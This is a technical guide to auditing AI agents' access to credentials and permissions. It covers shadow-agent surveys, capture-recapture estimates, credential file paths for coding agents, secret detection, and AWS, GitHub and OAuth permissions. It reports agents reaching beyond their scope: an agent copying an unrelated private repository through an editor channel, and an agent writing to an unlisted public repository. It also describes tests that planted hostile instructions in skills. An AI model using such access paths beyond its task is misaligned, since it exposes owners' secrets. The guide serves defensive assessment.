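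The answers to that question add up to well over 100%, so respondents could choose several. The 43% is therefore the share of organisations that use shared accounts for at least some agents, which doesn't support the report's heading that most agents borrow an identity. On another question, about how an agent's access is typically determined, only 11% chose a shared or generic account. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

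Okta, another identity company, surveyed security chiefs for its *Global CISO Insights 2026* and found that 21% of organisations give agents shared credentials or service accounts with broad permissions. Differences in wording may explain much of the gap between these figures.

Baron's summary also says that 68% of organisations can't clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's. But that figure counts every organisation that didn't answer "very clearly", so it probably includes some that can tell the two apart fairly well.

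### How often companies find agents they didn't know about

The best-known figure on unknown agents comes from a larger survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), which collected 418 responses from IT and security professionals in January. The Alliance reported that 82% of organisations had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, and that 41% had done so more than once. Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire.

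Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes the 82% finding as enterprises that discovered at least one agent or workflow security or IT hadn't known about, so one forgotten automation is enough to count. The press release's headline says that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, which is a different claim, because a company that has discovered an agent now knows about it.

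This figure need not contradict the 68% of respondents who were highly confident that they could see their agents, though the Alliance thinks it does. A company that searches well will find more unknown agents and may have good reason for its confidence. Token Security's *65 Percent of Enterprises Have Already Experienced AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) suggests instead that security teams can see the agents they approved but miss coding agents on laptops and automations that employees built themselves. That fits with unknown agents turning up most often in internal automation or scripting (51%), which a scan for named products covers badly.

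### Estimating how many agents the search missed

A company can estimate how many of its agents it hasn't found by comparing two independently compiled lists of them. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. *Estimating IPv4 address space usage with capture-recapture* (Zander, Andrew and Armitage, 2013) used it to estimate how many internet addresses were in use.

In an invented example, a scan of laptops and servers finds 80 agents, the identity provider lists 50, and the assessor matches 32 across the two lists. The scan therefore found 64% of the identity provider's agents (32 of 50). If it also found 64% of all the company's agents, the company has 125 agents in total (80 ÷ 0.64).

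With n₁ and n₂ for the lengths of the lists and m for the number of agents on both, the formula is:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 80 × 50 / 32 = 125

The two lists together contain 80 + 50 − 32 = 98 different agents, so the estimate implies that both missed another 27.

*Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* counts infections with a version for small samples, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1. Here, that version gives about 124 agents, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 105 to 143. Even if all the method's assumptions hold, the number of unseen agents could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 45.

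*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* sets out four assumptions: the lists are independent, the matching is correct, every member of the population has the same chance of appearing on a list, and the population does not change between lists. The last assumption is fairly easy to satisfy by compiling both lists in the same week.

Matching agents between the two sources is harder, because the scan may record a program on a laptop while the identity provider records an application and an email address. If the assessor fails to match 4 of the 32 agents that appear in both, the estimate rises from 125 to 143.

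Agents don't all have the same chance of appearing on each list, either. Suppose 10 of the identity provider's 50 agents run entirely in a vendor's cloud, where a scan of the company's machines can't find them. The assessor should count those separately. The estimate for the rest is 80 × 40 / 32 = 100, and adding the 10 cloud agents gives 110 instead of 125. The estimate doesn't include agents that could never appear on either list, such as a containerized script that uses a static API key.

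### When the lists depend on each other

Two lists are dependent if an agent's presence on one changes its chance of being on the other. An IT department may install an approved agent on company laptops and also register it with the identity provider, so it is likely to be on both lists, while a script an employee wrote for personal use is likely to be on neither. The lists then overlap more than they would by chance, which makes the estimate too low.

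*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* warns of the same problem in hospital data, because the practitioners who code a diagnosis are often also responsible for reporting it to the other registers. Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If employees use either the desktop or the web version of an agent, but seldom both, the overlap is too small.

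Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, measure dependence with an odds ratio. In the example, an odds ratio of 2 means that the odds of the scan finding an agent are twice as high if the identity provider lists it. The scan alone found 48 agents and the identity provider alone listed 18, so the number missed by both is:

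Unseen agents = odds ratio × 48 × 18 / 32 = odds ratio × 27

| Odds ratio | Unseen agents | Total agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 14 | about 112 |
| 1 (independent lists) | 27 | 125 |
| 2 | 54 | 152 |

Every odds ratio fits the observed counts equally well, so the assessor can't tell from the lists which row is right. A third list, perhaps from billing records, lets the assessor check for dependence between pairs of lists. The assessor must still make an assumption about how all three are related, and can't test it with the data.

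Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, applied the method to a related problem, estimating how many actions by AI agents were missing from every log. In a live test that met the method's conditions, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs. But in a simulation where the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that another source couldn't see, the interval contained the true number only 18.7% of the time. The interval was barely wider than before, so an assessor could not have told from the result that it was unreliable.

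Approved agents are easier to find in almost every source, so for most companies the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. An assessor in the invented company could report the 98 agents found, a likely total of 125 to 152, and the odds ratios that range assumes. The remaining time would be best spent searching places neither list covers, such as containers and scripts that use their own API keys.

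## Listing the credentials an agent can read on its host

Once the assessor has recorded the agent's host, operating-system user and tools, they can search the host for credentials. The list should include credentials unrelated to the agent's task, like the Railway token at PocketOS, and credentials the agent can use without seeing them, such as a login that another program completes on request.

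### Rules to settle before the search

The list of credentials should never contain the keys themselves, because a thief who got the list could use them. BoostSecurity's *Bagel* (2026), a free scanner for developers' computers, reports what kind of secret it found and where. According to BoostSecurity's *Unveiling Bagel*, the scanner also gives each secret a fingerprint, a fixed-length code calculated from the secret's value. Copies of a key have the same fingerprint, so the assessor can tell that eight files contain the same key without writing the key down.

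Bagel has to read a key to calculate its fingerprint, so BoostSecurity's statement that Bagel never reads secret values can't be literally true. The more important claim is that Bagel doesn't save or send the values.

Fingerprints protect long random keys well but weak passwords badly, because anyone who gets the list can calculate the fingerprints of millions of common passwords and look for a match. A keyed fingerprint prevents this by adding a secret number to the calculation, as long as the assessor stores that number separately from the list.

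The assessor also needs a rule for searching transcripts, the records that agent programs keep of their sessions. Transcripts are a good place to find credentials, but they may also contain private matters, such as an employee's questions about an illness or a dispute with a manager. Kramer's Blacklight toolkit can rank transcripts by size and date without opening them, and its separate analysis program leaves raw chat text and credential values out of its reports. An employer can protect privacy further by scanning transcripts on the employee's own machine and collecting only the type and location of each finding. If someone has to read a passage to judge whether a string is a real password, the employee can do it. The employer should tell staff about the search beforehand and, in some countries, must consult their representatives.

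### Two searches and the difference between them

The first search should run as the agent's own operating-system user, inside its sandbox, and start the same way the agent does. A scheduled task's environment variables often differ from those in a developer's terminal, so a search that the developer starts by hand can miss a key the agent receives. The simplest method is to run the scanner once in place of the agent, in the same scheduled task or container.

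Asking the agent to list its own credentials is a poor substitute. The model may refuse, miss some credentials or make some up, and any key it finds may go to the model provider as part of the conversation.

An agent's tools can also run under different restrictions. In April 2026, Microsoft reported that the isolation around the command tool in Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action didn't cover its file-reading tool, which could still read secrets on the build runner. Anthropic fixed this on 5 May. A scanner run only through the command tool would have missed those secrets. The assessor should test each tool separately, for example by putting a made-up key where the sandbox should block access and asking the agent to read it with each tool.

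The second search runs with administrator rights, outside the sandbox. Comparing the two lists shows how many credentials the sandbox and file permissions keep the agent from reading.

| Found by | Usual meaning |
|---|---|
| Both searches | The agent can read the credential now |
| The administrator's search only | File permissions or the sandbox keep the agent out |
| The agent's search only | The credential exists only in the agent's session, or the administrator's search missed it |

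The shop's sales agent runs on the office server under the developer's account. The first search finds the database password, the storage key in the forgotten settings file and the developer's SSH key. The second search also finds the bookkeeper's payroll password, which is in a folder the developer's account can't open.

The agent may still be able to reach the payroll password. If the developer's account can run commands as an administrator without a password, the agent can do the same and open the folder. Permission to start containers on the server often gives the same access, because a new container can include any folder on the machine. In either case, the payroll password belongs on the first list.

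The administrator's list is often missing credentials that are on the agent's list. An administrator can't necessarily open another user's locked keychain, and a search of the disk won't find a key that a program received at startup and holds only in memory.

### Environment variables, project files and saved logins

Environment variables are a sensible place to start, since many programs receive their API keys through them. On Linux, a program can usually also read the variables that other programs under the same account started with, so an agent that shares a service account may be able to read those programs' keys too.

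The next credentials to list are those in the files of the project the agent works on. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal code repositories it monitored in 2025, compared with 5.6% of public ones. The search has to cover old versions of files too. Netwrix's *Your AI coding assistant is leaking secrets* (2026) gives the example of the file where Claude Code keeps a project's MCP settings, which teams are supposed to share through the repository. If a developer commits a token in that file and later removes it, anyone with the full history can still read the token. Build runners often download only the latest version, so the same project may expose more credentials on a laptop than on a runner.

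Agent programs have their own login files. Kramer's catalogue, current as of July 2026, lists about 40 files and folders for OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Antigravity CLI. These are the most important for an assessment, with paths relative to the user's home folder.

| Program | Login file | Settings and MCP servers | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | `.codex/auth.json` | `.codex/config.toml` | `.codex/sessions/` |
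| Claude Code | `.claude/.credentials.json` | `.claude.json`, `.claude/settings.json` | `.claude/projects/` |
| Cursor | None in the catalogue | `.cursor/mcp.json` | `.cursor/chats/` |
| Antigravity CLI | None in the catalogue | `.gemini/antigravity-cli/mcp_config.json` | `.gemini/antigravity-cli/conversations/` |

The two login files can contain refresh tokens as well as access tokens, and may give access to more than the user's account with the model provider. SecretSpec's *Claude Code Stores OAuth Tokens in Plaintext* reports that, on a Linux machine, the Claude Code file also held access tokens for the remote MCP servers the user had logged in to.

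A login can exist even when the usual path is empty. Anthropic's *Authentication* explains that Claude Code uses the system's encrypted keychain on a Mac, but uses the file if it can't write to the keychain, as can happen when someone logs in remotely. A user can also move the file by setting the environment variable `CLAUDE_CONFIG_DIR`. According to OpenAI's *Authentication*, Codex can also use either a file or the system's credential store, and an environment variable sets the file's folder. The assessor should read these variables in the agent's environment before searching the usual paths.

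People also copy login files between machines. OpenAI has a guide to copying a Codex login file to a trusted build runner and keeping the refreshed version between runs. A company that follows it has a personal login on a shared machine, and possibly in the storage that keeps the file between jobs.

Command-line tools for cloud providers and code-hosting sites save logins too, usually in a few well-known folders. One file can contain several credentials. For example, an AWS credentials file can have an entry for each of several accounts. StepSecurity, whose software inventories developers' machines, therefore counts files and credentials separately. The assessor's list should have one row per credential.

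A single MCP settings file may contain a GitHub token, a Slack token and a database password. Netwrix cites a count by the security company Trend Micro in which 48% of 19,402 MCP servers came with a recommendation to store credentials in plain text. Netwrix concludes that almost half of MCP servers store them that way, but that doesn't follow because users can ignore the recommendation. A settings file may instead contain only the name of an environment variable, with the key stored elsewhere on the host.

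Some of these files are also copied to other machines. Netwrix reports that Cline, an agent that runs inside the VS Code editor, keeps its MCP settings in an unencrypted file, and that the editor uploads this file to GitHub if the user has turned on settings synchronisation. The list should note such copies.

### Credentials an agent can use without reading a key

A file search will find the private SSH keys in a user's home folder, and a scanner can usually detect whether a passphrase protects each one. The search won't find access through a key agent, a small program (unrelated to AI) that holds unlocked SSH keys and signs login requests for other programs. With forwarding turned on, a key agent on a developer's laptop also signs requests from programs on a remote machine the developer has logged in to. An AI agent on that machine can log in to other systems as the developer while the connection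 lasts, even though the remote disk contains no key.

Other tools create similar access without notifying the user. In *If You Run Long-Running Agents, Your VS Code Might Be Leaking Credentials*, Huang describes running the assistant OpenClaw on a small computer of his own. He gave it a GitHub token limited to the repository it needed and turned off SSH key forwarding. When he asked it to copy an unrelated private repository, it failed. He then connected to the machine with VS Code to work on something else, and the same request succeeded. The editor had opened a channel that let any program running under his account use his GitHub login until he disconnected.

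The agent's access therefore changed during the day without any change to its settings. A search at night would have missed the change. The assessor should run the agent's search at least twice, once when the machine is idle and once when its usual user is connected with their normal tools.

Keychains encrypt their contents but usually stay unlocked while the user is logged in, and some entries are available to any program the user runs. The assessor therefore needs to test access directly. They can try to read each entry from the agent's user account, with nobody present to approve an access prompt, then record whether the attempt succeeded and discard the value.

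The security company Silverfort and Anthropic disagree about whether such a prompt should appear. Expert Insights' *Disputed Research Suggests Claude Code CLI Leaks Credentials On macOS* reports that Silverfort considers its absence for Claude Code's keychain entry a design flaw, partly because Anthropic's own desktop program does show one. Anthropic closed Silverfort's report within 19 minutes, without treating the behaviour as a vulnerability. An attacker would already need to be running code as the user, which is a reasonable ground for a software maker to exclude the case. It is less helpful to an assessor, because an agent under the user's account already runs code as the user. The assessor should therefore list the entry if it opens without a prompt.

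After a login, the browser keeps a cookie that lets it act as the user without asking for the password. Browsers often encrypt their cookies with a key from the keychain, so the same test applies. But an agent that controls the user's browser doesn't need to copy a cookie, because it can open a site where the user is already logged in. For that kind of agent, the assessor should list the accounts logged in on the browser profile it uses.

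### Other users' folders and the metadata service

On a shared machine, the agent's search should include other users' home folders. File permissions normally keep these private, but Netwrix describes an exception on Windows computers that also run Linux through Microsoft's WSL. Windows restricts Claude Code's login file to its owner, while in Linux the same file appears with default permissions that let every user read it. Giving the agent a separate Linux account therefore wouldn't stop it from reading the owner's login.

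A search of the disk won't find credentials that come from a cloud machine's metadata service. If the network tests show that the agent can get a credential from that service, the credential needs a row with its expiry time.

### Transcripts, logs and debug output

When a user pastes a password into a prompt, or an agent runs a command that contains one, the program saves it to disk with the rest of the session, and the next agent on the machine can read it. GitGuardian's *Extending our mission with developer endpoint protection* says that around 40% of the high-risk and critical secrets in its analysis of developers' machines were in AI tools' folders and log files. GitGuardian was launching a product that searches these places, and doesn't say how many machines the figure covers. It also says that no traditional scanner looks there, although Bagel already searched the chat logs of four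 AI tools in February.

Sometimes a tool puts a credential into the conversation without the user or the model doing anything wrong. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, the most detailed study of how this happens, took a random sample of 17,022 of the 170,226 skills (10%) in a large public marketplace. It searched their instructions and code for words and patterns associated with credentials, then narrowed the results to 3,156 skills that seemed to handle credentials unsafely.

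They ran each of these skills with Claude Code in an isolated container holding made-up credentials, each with a unique marker, and watched the network, files and program output for the markers. Each skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times with hostile instructions planted in the material it read. Three reviewers then examined the 1,427 skills that had behaved suspiciously and compared what each did with what it was supposed to do. They confirmed leaks in 520 skills, of which they judged 83 malicious and 437 careless.

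Debug output accounted for 73.5% of the vulnerabilities. Developers often have a script print a value, such as a login token, to check that it works, then forget to remove that line before publishing. In an ordinary program, the value appears on the developer's screen, but an agent program captures the printed text and adds it to the model's context, the text the model works from. The token can then appear in a transcript or in the agent's reply to anyone who asks for it. One skill for Google's office software printed both the access token and the refresh token.

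The percentage is 1,007 of the 1,371 separate problems in the careless skills, and excludes the malicious skills. Debug output affected 352 skills, or about 2% of the sample. The true share may be higher, because the first step discarded any skill without a recognisable keyword and each container ran for at most two minutes. All the skills came from one marketplace, but the problem probably isn't limited to it, because the cause lies in how agent programs treat printed text.

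An assessor can put a made-up key with a unique marker in the agent's environment, let the agent do its normal work for a few days, and then search its transcripts and logs for the marker. If the marker appears, real keys stored in the same place probably end up in those records too.

### How complete the list of places is

Attackers also keep lists of places to look for credentials, and their lists are growing. GitGuardian (2026) analysed a version of the Mini Shai-Hulud malware that spread through npm packages on 4 August. That version searches 469 file locations, up from 189 in an earlier version whose source code the attackers published in May.

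| Operating system | Earlier version | August 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | 89 | 290 |
| Windows | 12 | 50 |
| macOS | 88 | 129 |
| Total | 189 | 469 |

The additions include files belonging to AI agents (such as Cursor, Codex and OpenClaw), build systems, cloud tools and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux, the new version also tries to read every user's home folder if it has permission, while the earlier version was limited to the current user's.

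The assessor can use these numbers to judge roughly how complete a search is. A search of 30 places on a Linux server is far narrower than one criminals already run automatically. The fair comparison for that server is 290 locations, because the total of 469 covers three operating systems. Blacklight's list of about 40 covers only four agent programs, so it can supply only part of a full search.

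Even a search of all 290 would miss a key that a home-made agent keeps in a file with an unusual name. The assessor can find such files by searching the contents of every file the agent can read, and by recording which files the agent's program opens during a normal run. Both methods also find login files that someone has moved.

### Recognising a credential

Scanners recognise credentials in several ways, each prone to different errors. The simplest is to look for files where programs are known to store credentials. This finds even passwords that look like ordinary words, because each program always keeps its password in the same place. It misses copies stored elsewhere, and the files it finds may be empty or contain expired logins.

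A second method is to search for the fixed prefixes that many services put at the start of their keys. Some GitHub tokens begin with `ghp_`, some AWS key identifiers with `AKIA`, and Anthropic's API keys with `sk-ant-`. A match is strong evidence of a credential, though the string may be an example from a manual. A simple prefix search misses passwords, which have no fixed prefix, and encoded keys, because encoding hides the prefix. For example, the skills study found a developer's client secret published in an encoded form that anyone could decode.

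For keys without a prefix, scanners such as Bagel measure entropy, which is how varied the characters in a string are. Claude Shannon's formula is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the string made up of character i, and the result is in bits per character. The word "password" has eight characters, of which "s" appears twice and six others once each:

H = 6 × (1/8 × 3) + (2/8 × 2) = 2.75

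A scanner flags strings above some threshold, say 3.5 bits. Four examples show how well that works.

| String | Bits per character | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| password | 2.75 | A bad password |
| Summer2026! | 3.10 | A password that someone might well use for a database |
| k7Qz9mXc2RtL5vWb | 4.00 | An invented random key |
| 0123456789abcdef | 4.00 | The hexadecimal digits in order |

The formula counts characters and ignores their order, so it gives the last two strings the same score. Real files contain many harmless strings that score highly, such as file checksums and commit hashes. Short passwords score too low, because a string of n characters can't score higher than log₂ n. For 11 characters that limit is 3.46, so a threshold of 3.5 excludes every password of 11 characters or fewer, however random. Lowering the threshold brings in ordinary words. Scanners therefore usually combine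 entropy with context, such as the word "token" just before the string.

The Shai-Hulud 2 data shows how much noise a real search can produce. The malware ran the open-source version of TruffleHog, a scanner that defenders also use. GitGuardian found that the raw results contained 8.3 million occurrences of 339,000 unique strings. Many of the results were supposed logins for the file-sharing service Box, all of which the scanner had found in JavaScript that the malware brought with it. GitGuardian then processed the results with its own software, which left 33,185 unique secrets.

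That is about a tenth of the original number. Fewer than a tenth of the original strings may have remained, because GitGuardian also rescanned the stolen environment variables and may have added secrets the malware had missed. An assessor who reports raw results could overstate the number of credentials tenfold. Excluding the scanner's own folder from the search avoids one source of overcounting.

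### Testing whether a credential works

The most direct way to check whether a suspected key works is to try it. Leon's *How TruffleHog Verifies Secrets* explains that TruffleHog sends each suspected key to the service that would have issued it, in a free request that changes nothing. For the password manager Doppler, TruffleHog requests basic profile details. A similar AWS request returns the account and principal that a key belongs to, which the assessor can add to the list.

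A service's response to a test request can mislead the assessor about whether a key works. Leon mentions one service that returns an error for a valid key when the customer has made too many requests, and another that reports success for almost every request and shows whether the key worked only in the body of the reply. A network failure doesn't show whether the key is valid. GitLab's *Secret Detection Validity Checks* therefore allows three results: active, inactive and unknown. The assessor needs all three because the agent's firewall may block the test, and a key that works only from certain addresses will fail from the assessor's laptop.

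Testing credentials also has side effects. Truffle Security's *Verification caching* warns that repeated attempts can lock an account, so TruffleHog caches recent results with hashes of the secrets. Testing a decoy credential sets off its alert, so the security team should know when the tests will run. The assessor shouldn't test an employee's or customer's private credentials without the owner's permission. It is enough to record the location and ask the owner.

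Many credentials can't be tested automatically. According to GitGuardian's 2026 report, a team that acts only on secrets a tool has confirmed as valid will therefore miss 46% of the critical ones. The missed secrets include private keys, passwords and tokens for a company's own systems.

"Critical" here means a score of at least 85 out of 100 on GitGuardian's own risk scale. The data comes from open cases in its American customers' accounts. GitGuardian sells this scoring, so it has an interest in showing that validity alone isn't enough to judge risk. The figure is still plausible, since an internal database has no public address where a scanner could test a password. Of the 1.3 million secrets that can't be checked, GitGuardian rated only about 7% as critical (17,000) or high-risk (80,000).

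The assessor should therefore keep "unknown" findings on the list and look for other evidence. A scanner can't check the shop's database password from outside, but the server's log shows that it works every Monday. For private keys, public records sometimes provide evidence. GitGuardian and Google compared a million leaked private keys with the public records of website certificates, without logging in anywhere, and matched 4.5% of the keys to trusted certificates.

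A valid result shows only that the issuer still accepts the credential. GitGuardian estimates that about 10% of valid secrets are inherently low-impact, such as tokens for test systems.

### One row of the list

Here is the row for the storage key on the shop's server, with its columns listed vertically to fit the page. The permissions entry remains unknown because nothing on the server shows that the key can delete the backups.

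| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent and host | Sales agent, office server |
| Credential | API key for cloud storage |
| Location | Settings file of an abandoned project, in the developer's home folder |
| Fingerprint | 7c41…e9 (keyed) |
| Other copies | One, in the developer's command history |
| Found by | Both searches |
| Tool that can read it | Commands on the server |
| Approval or unlocking needed | None |
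| Detection method | Key prefix |
| Status | Active on 1 December 2026, tested with a request for account details |
| Owner | Unknown; the developer thought the project's keys had been revoked |
| Permissions | Unknown |

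## Working out what data and actions each access opens

The shop's list still gives the storage key's permissions as unknown. To fill in that entry, the assessor must find out which principal the key represents, what that principal may do, and which limits apply. Together, these determine which records the agent could read, change or delete.

The key's name doesn't show what the key can access. The developer called it `product-photos` because the abandoned project was a picture gallery, but the storage provider doesn't use the name to decide what to allow. Crane created the Railway token at PocketOS to manage web domains, but it could also delete a production disk. A key's permissions can also grow after it is named. If an administrator adds the key's principal to a group with wider access, every key for that principal gains the same access, including forgotten copies.

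### Finding the principal

Suppose the shop keeps its backups with AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The request that tests whether an AWS key works, GetCallerIdentity, also identifies the key's principal. According to AWS's *GetCallerIdentity*, the request needs no permissions and works even if an administrator has explicitly denied it.

For the shop's key, the reply shows a user called `gallery` in the account that holds the live backups. The developer had thought the key belonged to a test account. If the key had come from a cloud role, the reply would have shown the role and its temporary session. The assessor should record whether the key belongs to a user or a role, because AWS applies some limits differently to each. If the reply shows the root user, the account's original owner, the assessor has little left to work out, since AWS gives that user full access by default.

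### How AWS combines allow, deny and limits

An AWS policy is a document that allows or denies certain actions on certain resources. AWS has nine types of policy, six of which matter most here.

| Policy | Where an administrator attaches it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Identity-based policy | A user, group or role | Gives permissions |
| Resource-based policy | A resource, such as a stored secret | Gives permissions to the principals it names |
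| Permissions boundary | A user or role | Limits what identity-based policies can give |
| Service control policy | One or more accounts | Limits what the accounts' users and roles can do |
| Resource control policy | One or more accounts | Limits what anyone can do to the accounts' resources |
| Session policy | A temporary session | Limits that session |

AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* explains that permissions from identity-based and resource-based policies add up, while other policy types can only limit them. An explicit deny in any policy overrides every allow. If no policy mentions an action, AWS refuses it, which is called an implicit deny. An allow elsewhere can sometimes override an implicit deny.

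For a user and a resource in the same account, the effective permissions E are, in most cases:

E = (((I ∩ B) ∪ R) ∩ S ∩ C) − D

I is what the identity-based policies allow, B is what the boundary allows, and R is what resource-based policies grant to that user by name. S is what the service control policies allow, C is what the resource control policies allow, and D is whatever any policy explicitly denies. If there is no boundary, B includes everything. S and C likewise include everything if there are no policies of their type.

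The user `gallery` has one identity-based policy, with this statement:

```
{ "Effect": "Allow", "Action": "s3:*", "Resource": "*" }
```

S3 is AWS's file storage, and the asterisks cover every S3 action on every resource. A more cautious administrator later added a boundary:

```
{ "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": ["s3:ListBucket", "s3:GetObject",
             "s3:PutObject", "s3:DeleteObject"],
  "Resource": "*" }
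```

The boundary allows only listing, reading, writing and deleting files. The shop also has a service control policy that allows everything except deleting files from the invoices bucket (a bucket is S3's top-level container for files). The key for the shop's email service is in AWS Secrets Manager, which stores credentials, and a resource-based policy on that secret lets `gallery` read it.

| Request | Identity-based policy | Boundary | Service control policy | Secret's own policy | Result |
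|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a backup | Allows | Allows | Allows | None | Allowed |
| Delete a backup | Allows | Allows | Allows | None | Allowed |
| Delete an empty bucket | Allows | No mention | Allows | None | Denied |
| Delete an invoice | Allows | Allows | Denies | None | Denied |
| Read the email service's key | No mention | No mention | Allows | Allows | Allowed |

In the last result, `gallery` can read a secret even though its boundary doesn't mention Secrets Manager, which the administrator probably didn't expect. A boundary's implicit deny doesn't limit a resource-based policy that names a user in the same account. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* gives a similar example, in which a user retrieves a secret even though his boundary doesn't allow it. (IAM is AWS's system for managing identities and permissions.) An explicit deny in the boundary would have stopped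 him.

For a role, however, the permissions boundary does apply when the secret's policy names the role itself (AWS, 2025). When the policy names a particular session of that role, the boundary applies only if it contains an explicit deny.

The protection for invoices is also weaker than it looks, because `gallery` can't delete an invoice but can replace it with a blank file. The shop never turned on versioning, a setting that makes S3 keep older copies, so a replaced invoice or a deleted backup would be gone. With versioning on, an ordinary deletion would only hide the file, and removing the old copy would take a further permission that this boundary doesn't include.

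The assessor needs to read each policy in full, including its conditions. Since September 2025, AWS has supported conditions and individual resources throughout service control policies (AWS, 2025), so a limit may apply to one bucket but not another.

### What the policy simulator leaves out

AWS's IAM policy simulator evaluates policies without sending real requests, so an assessor can test delete permissions without deleting anything. AWS updated the simulator on 30 July 2026, so older descriptions of its limits are unreliable. *IAM policy testing with the IAM policy simulator* and *How to simulate policies*, both from AWS, describe several remaining gaps.

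| Gap | Likely error |
|---|---|
| The simulator ignores resource control policies | It reports access that AWS would refuse |
| It doesn't know real conditions, such as the caller's network address | It usually reports a denial when the assessor leaves a value out |
| It doesn't evaluate resource-based policies for roles | It misses whatever those policies give or forbid |
| In the web console, it can include resource-based policies for only four services | It misses access to other resources, including secrets |
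| It may be wrong about network endpoint policies, roles that take on other roles, and resources with several policies | It could err in either direction |

The fourth gap would affect the shop's assessor. The four services are S3, two messaging services and an archive service, so the console would wrongly show that `gallery` can't read the email service's key. The assessor could get the right answer by supplying the secret's policy through the simulator's command-line interface, but would first have to find that policy some other way.

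Conditions can mislead in the same way. For example, a policy might allow access only from the office network, where the agent runs. If the assessor forgets to give the simulator the office's IP address, the simulator returns a denial, even though AWS would accept the agent's real request. An assessor who treats the simulator's denials as proof will therefore tend to report too little access.

The July update added a way to run the simulation as if a particular policy had been removed, which Classmethod's *I Tried Out "PolicyExclusionList," a New Feature of IAM Policy Simulator* (2026) demonstrates. An assessor can use it to find out whether a single deny is the only thing preventing an agent from deleting live data.

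### Broad and fine-grained GitHub tokens

GitHub's permissions are easier to list than AWS's, but some of the most important powers don't appear in the list. People usually connect an agent to GitHub with a personal access token, which acts on behalf of the person who created it. The older kind, now called classic, uses scopes, which are named bundles of permissions. GitHub (2022) describes these read and write scopes as broad, and the `repo` scope covers reading and writing in every repository the user can access. Fine-grained tokens, which became generally available in March 2025, are much narrower.

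| | Classic token | Fine-grained token |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories | All that the user can access | Those of one user or organisation, or a selection of them |
| Permissions | A few broad scopes | Separate permissions, usually with a choice of read or write |
| Changing build workflow files | Needs the `workflow` scope | Needs the Workflows permission |
| Contributing to public projects where the user isn't a member | Works | Not supported |
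| Approval by the organisation | Not for each token | Owners can require it |

*Fine-grained repository permissions* lists 36 permissions for repositories alone. One of them, Agent secrets, is for managing the encrypted secrets that GitHub's Copilot coding agents use, so an agent with that permission could interfere with another agent's credentials.

Developers sometimes have a good reason for using a classic token. When fine-grained tokens left beta, GitHub (2025) said they couldn't cover several organisations at once or call the APIs for packages and code checks. GitHub still lists gaps, which it says are temporary. A developer who needs one missing feature may create a classic token, and the agent then gets write access to every repository the developer can reach.

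How to inspect a GitHub token depends on its type. When a request uses a classic token, GitHub's response includes an `X-OAuth-Scopes` header that lists the token's scopes. With a fine-grained token, the assessor can request a list of repositories as long as the token has at least one permission. Gato-X, a tool for testing the security of GitHub accounts, relies on this. The list includes public repositories as well as the private ones the token can access, so a long list may overstate the token's access. The token's owner can see its exact permissions in GitHub's settings.

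### Build workflows and public repositories

A workflow is a file in a repository that tells a build runner what to do, and the runner often receives the project's secrets. An agent that can change the workflow can make the runner use those secrets for other purposes. GitHub therefore requires a separate permission to change workflow files.

An agent may not need the Workflows permission to run code with a repository's secrets. Most workflows run other files from the repository, such as test scripts, and anyone with ordinary write access can change those. Haulos warns in *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access* that an agent able to push code that changes what an existing workflow does can run code on a machine with repository secrets and unrestricted network access. An assessor who finds write access without the Workflows permission should check which workflows run on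 branches the agent can change, and which secrets they receive. Rules that protect the main branch don't prevent this if a push to any other branch also starts a build.

An agent that can write to a public repository can publish what it has read elsewhere. Haulos, who develops a system for running coding agents in isolation, had limited his agent's GitHub credential to two repositories. In a security test, the agent still created an issue in a third, which was public. The credential belonged to a GitHub App, an integration with its own identity. Haulos attributes the result to GitHub's policy of letting any authenticated user or app open issues in any public repository.

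His test doesn't fully prove that, since the third repository belonged to the same organisation, where the app was also installed. It does show that the agent could write to at least one repository that wasn't on the selected list. Haulos adds that personal access tokens can let an agent create a new public repository and copy private material into it. An assessor can check for both by using the agent's token to open an issue in a public repository set up for the test, and then to try to create a new public repository.

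### Delegated access through OAuth

Office agents more often get their access through OAuth. When the shop's manager connects a scheduling agent to her work account, the provider shows her a consent screen listing the scopes the agent's developer requested. If she agrees, the provider records the grant and issues tokens. The agent can then act for her, but only in ways that both the scopes and her own permissions allow.

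Her own permissions change over time. If the scopes cover every file she can open and the accountant later shares a folder with her, the agent can read that folder too, even though nobody has changed its settings or asked for new consent.

Scope names can be as misleading as key names. In Graph, Microsoft's interface to office data, the delegated permission `Mail.Read` lets an application read the signed-in user's mail. The application permission of the same name needs no signed-in user and covers every mailbox in the organisation unless an administrator has restricted it. Google's `drive` scope covers all of a user's files, while `drive.file` covers only files that the application created or the user opened with it. The assessor needs to record the type of grant as well as the scope name.

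The identity provider's administration pages show what access was granted. Asking employees what they agreed to isn't enough, because an administrator can consent for the whole company, and then nobody else sees the consent screen.

When an agent has a refresh token, the scopes of the original grant matter more than those of any single access token. OAuth lets a program use the refresh token to request a new access token with any or all of the scopes in the original grant, but no others. If an assessor finds an access token that only allows reading a calendar, but the refresh token beside it can be used to get one that also allows sending mail, the wider grant is the one to record.

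Some providers support token introspection, in which an authorised program sends a token to the server that issued it to check whether it is active. The reply may also include the token's scopes, user, client and expiry time. Introspection is mainly for the services that receive tokens, so the assessor usually needs an administrator's help to use it. Many access tokens contain their scopes in a form that anyone can decode on their own machine, but a decoded token doesn't show whether the provider has since revoked it.

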